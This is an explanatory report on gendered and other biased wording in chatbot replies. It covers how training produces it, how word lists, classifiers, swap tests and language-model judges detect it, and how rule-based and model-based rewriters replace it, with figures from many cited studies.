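# Reducing Gendered and Other Biased Wording in Chatbots by Detection, Word Replacement and Retraining

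## Biased wording in chatbot replies and the ways to change it

Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a program that composes text one word at a time from patterns in a very large body of writing. That writing contains stereotypes, insults and outdated terms for people, such as "chairman" for anyone who leads a meeting, and some of these turn up in the chatbot's replies. Developers can reduce them in several ways. One is to detect biased or needlessly gendered words (words that mark a person as male or female, such as "she" or "king"), replace them with neutral ones, and train the chatbot further on the corrected replies.

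The idea of changing vocabulary to weaken stereotypes is older than language models. Bartl and Leavy (2024) recount in *From Showgirls to Performers* that feminist linguists have promoted it since the 1970s. Early that decade, two American editors, Casey Miller and Kate Swift, worked on a sex-education manual meant to encourage respect between girls and boys, and found that it used masculine pronouns throughout. Their 1980 handbook for writers and editors opened with "man" as a false generic, a term for a whole group that does not fit all its members. Style guides now advise against such words, and their use has slowly declined. In a web-text sample of 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), Bartl and Leavy still counted 44,004 uses of "spokesman" against 14,044 of "spokeswoman". Reformers argue partly that such words shape how people think about gender, which researchers can test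 on readers.

### How a model comes to write "she"

Biased wording was a smaller problem in early chatbots. ELIZA, from 1966, matched keywords and assembled its answers from prepared text, and a later type used machine learning only to choose among replies that people had already written. An editor could review and correct these texts, but a language model writes a new reply each time. In *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore rate the bias of the two older types as low and that of language-model chatbots as high. A chatbot that keeps learning from its users can also get worse after release. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within a day of its release because it had picked up abusive language from Twitter users.

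Chatbots learn to write "she" for a nurse during training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's first guesses are close to random. Over millions of sentences, the training procedure makes small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until words that fit the patterns of real text become more probable. This stage is usually called pre-training, the term used in *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The finished model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program picks among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

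In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" as the next word and 3.1% to "he". A program that drew words in these proportions would write "she" roughly seven times for every "he". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he". "Nurse" does not specify a gender as "man" does, but the model treated it as strong evidence of one.

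When the training text is public, researchers can trace such numbers back to it. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the open corpus behind the language model OLMo, for sentences that contain both an occupation and a gendered word. Only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words, and "homemaker" had the highest share at 84.8%. After pre-training, the model's output largely followed the same pattern. The output can exaggerate the pattern, an effect also found in experiments with dialogue models.

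After pre-training, developers normally use fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts) and methods that reward preferred answers. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds of a female character rose at each stage, and by the end were 3.14 times those of the pre-trained model. For an occupation that started at even odds, that would mean women in about 76% of stories. But the ranking of occupations stayed stereotyped. Compared with the odds for an artist, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports the same combination in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

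The fine-tuning text offers no simple explanation for the shift either. It contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. So a model learns patterns from text, but word counts in that text do not always predict what the model writes.

### Four kinds of biased wording

"Biased wording" covers several problems, and a tool that handles one may be useless for another.

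Needlessly gendered words are the easiest to correct. A chairman and a chairwoman do the same job, so "chairperson" loses nothing that matters in most sentences. "Chairman" is a masculine generic when it is used for people of any gender. "Male nurse" is a related case, since "male" implies that a man in the job is an exception.

Slurs and insults denigrate a group outright. In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) give the example of "whore", which conveys contempt for women. Replacing such a word with a neutral synonym seldom helps, because the rest of the sentence is usually hostile too.

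A stereotyped description may contain no objectionable words. In LIGHT, a collection of dialogues that paid volunteers wrote for a fantasy game, the character sheet for "girl" includes the line "I regularly clean and cook dinner". In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) had three people check every character sheet for offensive content. Just over 2% of the sheets drew an objection from at least one of them, and these included none of the sheets that the researchers themselves picked out as gender-biased. If human readers miss such lines, a list of forbidden words is unlikely to catch them. The pattern extends well beyond gender. The survey's example of a stereotype is the association of "Muslim" with "terrorist".

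Association bias is a link between a group and a trait or role that affects the output even when no biased word appears. Gallegos and colleagues illustrate it with two questions about starting out as a data engineer, identical except that one concerns a man and the other a woman. The answer about the man covers finding useful data sources, while the answer about the woman covers developing technical skills, as if she still lacked them. The bias shows only when the two answers are compared. Association bias also occurs with race. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of the fictional workers that four models invented for 41 occupations, found that the share of housekeepers who were Hispanic was about 48 percentage points above the US labour statistics, even though "housekeeper" is a neutral word.

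### Three places to change the wording

Developers can intervene in the training data, during training, or in the finished reply.

Developers can rewrite texts before training a model on them. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of each text with the group words swapped, so a story about a grandmother also appears as a story about a grandfather. Neutral rewriting replaces the words instead, as when Bartl and Leavy change "newsmen" to "reporters" and "he" to "they". Developers can also commission new text, as Dinan and colleagues did when they asked people to write more varied female characters.

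Developers can change what a model learns from its training texts without changing the texts themselves. One method uses control tokens, which are markers added to the input to indicate which kind of wording the model should produce. Dinan and colleagues sorted every reply into one of four groups, depending on whether it contained only female words, only male words, both or neither, and added the matching marker to the text that preceded the reply. The model learns to associate each marker with a kind of wording, so the operator can later use the "neither" marker on every input to get replies with few gendered words.

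A separate program searches the finished reply for unwanted words and replaces them before the user sees it. This leaves the model unchanged and needs no access to it, so a company that rents its model from someone else can still use this method. Gallegos and colleagues add a category for methods that alter how a trained model chooses its words while it is writing.

### The loop of detection, replacement and retraining

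The loop connects the finished reply back to training. Suppose a user asks what will happen at a clinic appointment, and the chatbot drafts "The nurse will call you in when she is ready," although nobody has mentioned the nurse's gender.

The system first detects biased wording. A word list is enough to find "she", but the detector must also check the earlier conversation, because the pronoun would be correct if the user had written "my nurse is called Anna and she is lovely". The system then replaces the biased wording. Changing "she" to "they" in "when she is ready" gives "when they is ready", so the rewriter must also correct the verb, or drop the pronoun and write "when ready". The system stores the user's question with the corrected reply, and once it has collected enough of these pairs, the developer fine-tunes the model on them. This makes "they" more probable in replies to similar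 questions, and the detector then checks the model's new replies.

Until the model is retrained, its preference for "she" remains, and the detector has to catch it every time. Even retraining may change the model less than it appears to. If retraining moved half the probability of each gendered pronoun in the GPT-2 figures to "they", "she" would fall from 22.4% to 11.2% and "he" from 3.1% to 1.55%. The replies would contain half as many gendered pronouns, but about seven in eight of those would still be "she". Also, if the rewriter wrongly changes Anna's "she" to "they", that error becomes a training example.

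### Two counts and what they miss

To test whether these methods work, researchers mostly count words. Dinan and colleagues used two common measures: gendered words as a percentage of all words, and the male share, meaning male words as a percentage of all gendered words (their paper calls it "male bias"). The two can vary quite independently. In LIGHT, 0.94% of words were gendered, with a male share of 73.4%. Empathetic Dialogues, a set of conversations about feelings, had more gendered words, 2.07%, but a male share of only 53.45%. In Wizard of Wikipedia, whose conversations draw on encyclopedia articles, only about 0.08% of words were gendered, and the male share was 65.9%.

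They can also move in opposite directions when someone edits a text. Suppose a 1,000-word text contains 14 male and 6 female words, and an editor replaces 8 of the male words and 4 of the female words with one neutral word each.

| Version of the text | All words | Male words | Female words | Gendered words | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 14 | 6 | 2% | 70% |
| After neutral rewriting | 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 0.8% | 75% |
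| Original plus a gender-swapped copy (CDA) | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 50% |

The male share rose even though the rewriter removed more male words than female ones, because it removed a larger fraction of the female words (two thirds, compared with four sevenths of the male words). Swapping brings the male share to 50% but leaves the density of gendered words unchanged. The same edit can therefore look like a success or a failure if a paper reports only one of these measures. The male share also becomes less stable as the number of gendered words falls. When eight are left, changing one "he" to "she" shifts it by 12.5 percentage points, and when none are left it is undefined.

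Both counts depend on the word list used. The list Dinan and colleagues used lacked "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT. The counts also don't measure which roles men and women are given, so a text that calls ten engineers "he" and ten nurses "she" has a male share of 50%.

### Balance, neutrality and accuracy

Which count ought to move depends on the aim, and three different aims run through this research, often without anyone naming them.

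Balanced wording mentions each gender equally often. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", and it offered five endings that alternated between "she" and "he". Some measures reward this kind of balance. One, in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025), scores a model on how close its pronouns come to an even spread over many pronoun groups, including newer ones such as "xe" and "ze". With ten groups, a model that always wrote "she" would score 0.1 out of 1, and one that split evenly between "he" and "she" would score only 0.6. Singular "they", the most common neutral solution, earns no credit on this test because most models use it so often that including it would overwhelm the other pronouns' counts.

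A neutral reply does not mention gender or group, so "the nurse" stays "the nurse" or becomes "they". This approach typically fails through over-neutralisation, which removes a gender or group term that was accurate, relevant or wanted, such as "queen" in a story about a queen.

Accurate wording fits what the conversation has established. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, turn this into rules for a model that rewrites text. The model may use pronouns that match the cues in the original, neutral pronouns, or none. It may not add a gendered pronoun where the original gives no cue, or change the gender that the original gives, which is misgendering. When they tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025, the models added gendered pronouns that followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Where the original had explicit gendered pronouns, misgendering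 stayed below 5%. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a case of misgendering in which a model had to continue a wedding scene beginning "the nurse and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male, but some introduced a new man and made the nurse a woman he had met.

Calling an unnamed nurse "she" may be wrong for that particular nurse, even if it is accurate on average because most nurses are women. Gallegos and colleagues list agreement with a reference distribution as one possible definition of fairness, but add that no definition is universal. Gadhia and colleagues compare their stories with US labour statistics, which they treat as a reference point and expressly not as a target.

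Balancing pronouns across many replies does not prevent errors in individual ones. A chatbot that writes "she" for half of all unnamed nurses and "he" for the other half has a perfect male share, but every reply breaks the *ProText* rule against adding gendered pronouns. "They" is both neutral and accurate here, which is probably why so many rewriting tools favour it. It is no longer safe once the person has asked for "she" or "he". Kotek and colleagues note that using a neutral pronoun against someone's stated preference can be misgendering, and that transgender people recognise it as a common slight.

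## Tests of methods for detecting biased words

The loop can correct only what its detector finds. A detector can be a word list, a classifier trained on labelled examples, a swap test that changes the group in a question and compares the answers, or a language model that judges replies. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017) ran detectors for bias, hate speech and offensive language over collections of conversations, and suggested that developers might use them to clean the training data.

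### Word lists

A word-list detector locates every listed word in a text. People compile the lists by hand, and some are long, such as Bartl and Leavy's catalogue of 692 gendered terms. The method needs no training, and anyone can see why it flagged a word. It is often sufficient for words like "chairman" or "spokesman". Its typical errors are flagging correct uses of listed words, such as "she" for a nurse called Anna, and missing bias expressed in ordinary vocabulary.

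Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, give an idea of how well a detector can identify sexism from vocabulary alone. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. One of their detectors used only weighted word frequencies, so it works like a word list whose weights come from data. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "sexist" and "not sexist" classes. F1 combines precision and recall into one number (twice their product divided by their sum). The word-frequency detector scored 0.702 on the three dialects together, compared with 0.771 for AraBERT, a classifier that reads whole sentences. On Egyptian comments alone, it scored 0.563, compared with 0.732 for AraBERT.

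A hand-made list would probably do worse, since nobody can anticipate all the words that matter. Bazaid and Zubiaga chose their videos by topic, such as marriage or inheritance, because keyword searches find mainly explicit abuse.

### Trained classifiers and the CDial-Bias study

To build a classifier, people first label several thousand texts. A language model converts each text into a series of numbers, and training adjusts the model until its final layer assigns high probability to the label people chose. For a new text, the classifier outputs a probability for each label, and the operator sets how high a probability must be to flag the text.

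Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied this method in detail for dialogue in *Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems*. They searched Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, for keywords such as "housewife", "Henan people" and "programmer" under four topics, and collected 28,343 question-reply pairs in a dataset called CDial-Bias.

Twenty-six annotators, all native speakers, answered up to four questions about each reply. They first judged whether a reader needs the original question to tell whether the reply concerns bias. They then judged whether the reply expresses bias, discusses bias as a phenomenon, or does neither. If it did neither, they marked it irrelevant and stopped. Otherwise, they recorded which group it concerns and whether its attitude is biased, neutral or anti-bias. At least three people labelled each question-reply pair, and a pair counted as biased if any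 of them labelled it biased.

| Topic | Pairs | Biased | Neutral | Anti-bias | Irrelevant | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10,871 | 2,876 | 3,115 | 155 | 4,725 | 70 |
| Gender | 8,384 | 1,780 | 2,631 | 78 | 3,895 | 40 |
| Region | 5,031 | 1,586 | 1,525 | 197 | 1,723 | 41 |
| Occupation | 4,057 | 991 | 1,036 | 24 | 2,006 | 20 |
| All | 28,343 | 7,233 | 8,307 | 454 | 12,349 | 171 |

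The annotators agreed fairly well on attitude, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less, at 0.46, on whether a reply depended on its context.

Many biased replies contain nothing that belongs on a word list. For example, someone asked whether women generally get better grades than men at university, and the reply was that the researchers there are all men and the teachers all women. Other replies can't be interpreted without the question. Someone asked whether the Bai people of Dali are all bad-tempered, and the actual answer warned against generalising. If it had been "Yes, every one I've met", the reply alone would have looked harmless. The annotators needed the question to interpret the reply in about 39% of the pairs.

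Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on these labels using BERT, an early language model from Google. The best reached an F1 of 0.639 overall, weighted by class size, and 0.599 on biased replies. Random guessing in proportion to the labels scored 0.270 on biased replies. Baidu's commercial text censor, which looks for toxic language, scored 0.139, presumably because few of the biased replies were openly toxic.

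Showing the classifier the question along with the reply helped only slightly on context-dependent replies, where it scored 0.556 with the question and 0.533 without it. On self-contained replies, it scored higher without the question (0.704) than with it (0.678). The classifier apparently made poor use of the information that human readers had relied on.

BERT is old, and later classifiers have done better on other datasets. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.77 for bias and 0.88 to 0.90 for stereotypes. Missing context remains a problem, though. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's 2026 test, two trained classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with each of two prompt versions, all missed the same 14 sexist comments. Six of these were sexist only in light of the video or the surrounding thread, which the models had not received.

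Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, point out that earlier datasets lack neutral sentences that name a group. A classifier trained on them may treat the name itself as a sign of stereotyping. Their own dataset adds such sentences, for example facts from Wikipedia about the origin of a religion. They also argue that a classifier cannot recognise stereotypes about groups missing from its training data, and that it should give no answer for those groups. By that standard, a classifier trained on CDial-Bias should give no answer for any group outside the 171 that the dataset covers.

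### Swap tests

In a swap test for association bias, the tester sends the chatbot versions of a question that differ only in the group they mention. The tester then looks for differences between the answers, such as a higher job rating for one candidate.

*BiasAsker* (2023) automated this kind of questioning by combining 841 social groups with 8,110 properties that people attribute to groups. It asked ten chat systems the resulting questions and found bias in 20% of cases on average and 32.83% at most. The systems date from 2023 and the questions were deliberately provocative, so these figures don't show how often bias appears in ordinary use.

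Newer tests ask models to make more realistic decisions. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) has models rate people from 1 to 5 in 56 hiring, credit and rental scenarios. Some versions state the person's identity, some only hint at it, and others change the writing style. Changing the style matters because testers could mistake a model's reaction to informal language for a reaction to the person's group.

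Randomness causes many false alarms in tests that swap names or genders in a prompt. Suppose a model recommends a candidate in 70% of runs, whatever the candidate's name. Two single runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With 100 runs for each name, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points, so a tester needs many runs to find a small bias. Some differences are also appropriate. For example, a question about cancer screening should get different answers for a man and a woman.

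A swap test can show that a chatbot gives women different career advice than men, but it doesn't identify a word to replace. It is therefore useful for auditing a model but poorly suited to a loop of detection, word replacement and retraining.

### Language models as judges

A judge model receives the reply, usually with a definition of bias and sometimes with the conversation, and outputs a label or score. It needs few or no labelled examples and can use general knowledge that a small classifier lacks.

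Ratings by language models often agree fairly well with those by people. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4's ratings of conversational safety often matched human ratings as closely as people's ratings matched each other. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) checked two judge models on 100 stories that four people had also labelled. The models' labels matched the human majority in 78% to 80% of cases on stereotyping, 82% to 86% on which character had the higher status, and only about 69% on who the main character was. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a judge model's scores followed the same trend as human scores, but people gave higher scores to texts the model rated as mild and slightly lower scores to those it rated as severe.

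*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted models with trained classifiers on 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets. Small trained models did well, but Llama Guard 3, a model built to filter unsafe content, missed subtle bias. Detection was uneven across groups and weaker for texts that target more than one group.

Models with similar average scores can make very different mistakes. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, GPT-5.6 Terra got a slightly higher macro-F1 than AraBERT, 0.799 against 0.771. Of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, Terra missed 3% to 11%, depending on the test set, and the trained classifiers missed 12% to 26%. But 71% to 86% of Terra's errors were false alarms. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 harmless comments that only Terra had flagged. Thirty-five gave religious advice about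 modesty, such as a comment telling a "sister" that Muslim women have a duty to wear the hijab, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. The trained classifiers more often missed sexist comments, such as a pharmacist's claim that "spinsters" and divorced women take most psychiatric medication.

Terra's prompt already contained the annotators' definition of sexism. With a broader, gender-neutral definition, Terra raised even more false alarms, so the wording of the prompt matters, but better wording did not eliminate the false alarms. Earlier models also tended to label safe text as unsafe. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) reports a human check of 100 replies on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had disagreed about general safety. Of these, 88 were safe, and GPT-4 had labelled 70 of those 88 unsafe.

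Judges also have trouble with texts that mention bias to oppose it. Most of the models in *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) did poorly at separating sexist and anti-sexist posts from other political text. A chatbot that explains why a stereotype is wrong has to repeat the stereotype, so a detector that makes this error could remove replies that a developer wants to keep.

Typing errors can mislead a weak judge too. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with 3,822 model-written replies to leading questions. In one example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Each judge decided whether the reply favoured one of the two people or neither. The researchers then gave each word a 30% chance of a typing error and asked the judges again.

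| Judge | Neutral verdicts that became biased | Biased verdicts that became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

For Llama, the 240 changes are about 11% of the replies it had first called neutral. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral verdict requires understanding the whole text, while a fragment is enough to indicate bias. They did not check whether the judges' new verdicts followed a stereotype, so the numbers measure instability more than prejudice. Chatbots rarely misspell words, but users do, so a judge that reads the whole conversation will still encounter misspellings.

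### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if biased replies are rare. For example, if 3% of 10,000 replies are biased, a detector with 90% recall correctly flags 270 of the 300 biased replies. If it also flags 5% of the 9,700 harmless replies, it raises 485 false alarms, so its precision is 270 out of 755, or about 36%.

Benchmarks conceal this because they contain far more biased text. The next table applies the same detector to three different mixtures.

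| Share of biased texts | Right alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (the example) | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 25.5% (as in CDial-Bias) | 2,295 | 373 | 86% |
| 70% (as in the benchmark of Majumdar and colleagues) | 6,300 | 150 | 98% |

The example assumes a more accurate detector than Terra, which flagged 93% of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist and at least 18% of those that all three considered harmless. At those rates, if 3% of 10,000 replies were biased, the detector would raise 279 correct alarms and 1,746 false ones, a precision of 14%. Precision would probably be higher for a chatbot, because all the comments came from videos on gender topics, which most chatbot replies don't discuss.

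A system that replaces words automatically edits every reply the detector flags. In the example, it would edit 755 replies, nearly two thirds of them unnecessarily. If it also stored the edited replies for retraining, nearly two thirds of the new training examples would teach the model to change acceptable text. The harm depends on the edit. An unnecessary change to "chairperson" does little damage, but rewriting a sentence about religious dress may change its meaning.

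To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector could raise only 30 false alarms among 9,700 harmless replies, a rate of about 0.3%. Having a second detector check every alarm could achieve this. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 243 correct alarms and about 24 false ones would remain, a precision of 91%. In practice the mistakes overlap. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, the two trained classifiers and both Terra prompts all got the same 48 comments wrong.

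A detector that does poorly on individual cases can still be useful for comparing models. Zhou and colleagues used their best classifier to rate replies from four Chinese language models, and its ratings followed roughly the same pattern as human ratings of a sample. But one model, CDial-GPT, produced "I don't know" for 13 of 100 sampled questions, which lowered its bias score without making the opinions in its replies any fairer.

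### False alarms on texts by and about minorities

Detection methods wrongly flag some kinds of text more often than others. The best-known evidence comes from a word list used to clean C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The list was first made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs. C4's creators removed every page that contained a listed word.

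Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, grouped 100,000 pages that the list had removed by topic. Only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each page's variety of English. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

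Pages that mention sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage.

The dialect figures need some care because they come from a statistical model trained on tweets, and a high removal rate does not prove that each removal was a mistake. The list is also not the main reason the finished collection contains so little African American English. The share was 0.07% after filtering, and the removal rates imply that it was only about 0.11% before. Even so, the difference in removal rates is large, and a system that replaced the listed words would alter the same pages that the filter deleted. Some of those words are reclaimed slurs, which cause less offence when members of the group use them among themselves.

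Modern judges still raise more false alarms for some groups than for others. Terra's false alarms on religious advice were mainly on Muslim speech, and annotators from the same countries had unanimously labelled 23 of those 35 comments not sexist. Ryu and colleagues tested the effect of typing errors across seven categories of bias. A mixture of spelling, slang and punctuation noise produced 102 false shifts towards bias on religion and 101 on disability, compared with 39 on gender. Most of these shifts came from the weaker judges. A detector tuned only on gender could therefore look safer for other groups than it is.

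### Disagreement about what counts as biased

All these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, although people often disagree about them. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. They seem to have had different thresholds for sexism, since the strictest labelled 55.3% of comments sexist and the most lenient 32.4%. Carelessness does not explain the disagreement, because each annotator labelled at least 95% of the clear-cut test items correctly.

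The amount of bias recorded in a dataset depends on the rule for combining annotators' votes. About 24% of the comments are sexist if all three annotators must agree, 42% if two are enough, and 58% if one is. CDial-Bias used the one-vote rule, and Bazaid and Zubiaga used the majority. Terra flagged more than half of the comments that only one annotator had called sexist. The majority rule counts these as errors, but the one-vote rule would count them as correct.

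The detectors were wrong on 30% to 45% of the disputed comments and on 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. On each disputed comment, one of the three annotators disagreed with the majority, so a randomly chosen annotator would also be "wrong" a third of the time.

Ideally, a system would edit the clear cases and send the disputed ones to a person. To make this possible, Bazaid and Zubiaga trained classifiers on the share of annotators' votes instead of the majority label. The classifiers mostly matched the annotators better on disputed comments and worse on unanimous ones. None could reliably tell which comments were disputed. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, the best classifier picked out the disputed one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

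Developers partly choose whose judgement a detector follows. In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) tested how well language models reproduce the views of different demographic groups, using tweets labelled by six annotators of different ages and genders. They concluded that models need better calibration to the range of views. In a 2023 competition on similar data, the team that came first against the majority labels placed 14th to 16th when the organisers scored systems against the full spread of votes.

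### From benchmarks to live conversation

Most benchmark texts are unlike chatbot replies. Bazaid and Zubiaga used people's comments on videos, and several of the twelve datasets in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark consist of sentences that researchers wrote to test for bias. CDial-Bias contains dialogue, but each example has only one question and one reply. In a real conversation, the chatbot may write "she" to refer to Anna, whom the user mentioned twenty messages earlier.

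Studies of real conversations have few cases to work with. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) searched the Chinese replies in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, for words that mark an in-group or an out-group, and found that gendered pronouns for the out-group were comparatively rare. To estimate a detector's recall on such replies, researchers would have to read many unflagged ones to find the few biased ones it missed. If 3% of replies were biased, they would have to label about 10,000 to find 300 biased ones.

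Benchmark labels also record only whether a text is biased, but rewriting it requires knowing which words to change and whether changing them would help. A perfect detector would flag the biased Zhihu reply about researchers and teachers. But replacing "men" and "women" with "people" would turn it into nonsense, and no other word in it causes the bias.

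## Tests of word replacement and its effect on fluency and meaning

A program that replaces biased words has to find a neutral equivalent for each, repair the grammar around it and keep the rest of the meaning unchanged. Researchers had largely solved grammar repair for simple English sentences by 2021. Preserving the meaning is harder, and the most common evaluation scores hardly measure it.

### Dictionary lookup and agreement rules

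The simplest method is a dictionary that pairs each gendered word with a neutral one, such as "fireman" with "firefighter". It works well for nouns because most have one obvious replacement, although even short lists contain mistakes. For example, the list in *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) replaces "policewoman" with the plural "police officers".

Pronouns are less regular. "She" always becomes "they", but "her" becomes "their" in "her pen" and "them" in "belongs to her". "His" can become "their" or "theirs", and "he's" can become "they're" or "they've". Some verbs must change too. Sun and colleagues give the example "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up". "Grows" must become "grow" because its subject is "he", but "is" stays the same because its subject is "dream".

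The program first replaced every gendered word that has only one neutral form. A parser, which analyses a sentence's grammar, then found the verbs whose subject was "he" or "she", and a set of rules made those verbs plural. Finally, for words with more than one neutral form, such as "her", the program generated every possible version of the sentence and kept the one that GPT-2 rated most probable.

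*NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) used a parser to choose between "their" and "them", then corrected the verbs with LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. The checker also made changes unrelated to gender, such as changing "cause" to "because" in informal Reddit posts. Since "he's" can mean "he is" or "he has", the program turned "He's worked" into "They are worked".

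### Rewriters trained on the output of rules

Both teams then used their rules to create training data without labeling anything by hand. They ran the rules over gendered sentences, paired each sentence with its neutral version, and trained a small translation model to turn the gendered sentences into neutral ones. Sun and colleagues used 15 million sentences from Wikipedia, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues used about 2.3 million from Reddit.

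To test the results, people wrote a correct neutral version of each test sentence, called the reference. The word error rate is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the program's output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length.

| Test sentences | Unchanged text | Rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: 500 from five sources | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
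| NeuTral Rewriter: 500 from Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |
| NeuTral Rewriter: 500 from film subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| NeuTral Rewriter: 3,167 written for bias tests | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

Vanmassenhove and colleagues also counted the mistakes by hand. Their rules made 88 in the 4,167 sentences and their trained model made 14, six of which were only missing spaces or unknown characters. A model can outperform the rules that produced its training data, probably because the rules' correct changes follow a regular pattern and their mistakes don't. Sun and colleagues' model did slightly worse than their rules overall, but nearly half of its mistakes involved emojis, spaces and other rare symbols. The model correctly rewrote "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", where the rules left "dances" unchanged.

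Both rewriters from Sun and colleagues made more mistakes on sentences about women than on those about men. One reason is that "her" has two neutral forms, while "him" has only one. Another is that about 70% of the gendered sentences from Wikipedia were about men.

These error rates were measured under easy conditions. Sun and colleagues left out sentences that mention more than one person, and they say their model is unsuitable for text not selected this way. The NeuTral Rewriter, which its developers also proposed for cleaning training text, handles one sentence at a time and cannot change one person's pronouns while keeping another's. The reference rewrites in both tests also replace every "he" and "she" with neutral wording. A rewriter that changed "she" to "they" for a nurse called Anna would therefore be scored as correct, even if Anna had asked for "she".

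### Prompted language models

A developer can now instruct a language model to rewrite a reply in neutral wording. The model needs no rules and can take the whole conversation into account, but it can also change anything else in the text.

Early attempts at gender-neutral rewriting produced errors that a grammar rule would have prevented. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) tested rewriting by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model wrote "Does they come" and sometimes used "themselves" instead of "them", which changed the meaning of a sentence about a woman seeing another woman play to a person seeing themselves play. When the prompt included worked examples, the "themselves" errors fell from 20 to 4, but the verb errors fell only from 13 to 11. Current models probably make few mistakes of this kind.

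Prompting a language model may also work less well than using a system built for the purpose. In *GenWriter* (2025), Soundararajan and Delany rewrote biographies of nurses and surgeons to remove clues to the person's gender. Their system reduced measured bias by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons, and a classifier run on the biographies remained as accurate as before. A language model used alone reduced bias by 44% and 12%, and the classifier became somewhat less accurate, which suggests that the language model's rewrites lost more of the useful information.

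### French: replacing people with groups

English marks gender mainly on pronouns and a few nouns. French also marks it on articles, adjectives and some verb forms, so replacing one noun can require changes throughout the sentence.

Doyen and Todirascu (2025) built *GeNRe*, a French rewriter that replaces masculine plurals with collective nouns. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" (avid readers fund the newspaper) becomes "le lectorat assidu finance le journal" (the avid readership funds the newspaper). Replacing the noun also changes the article, adjective and verb. "Lectorat" is grammatically masculine, but this doesn't indicate the readers' gender.

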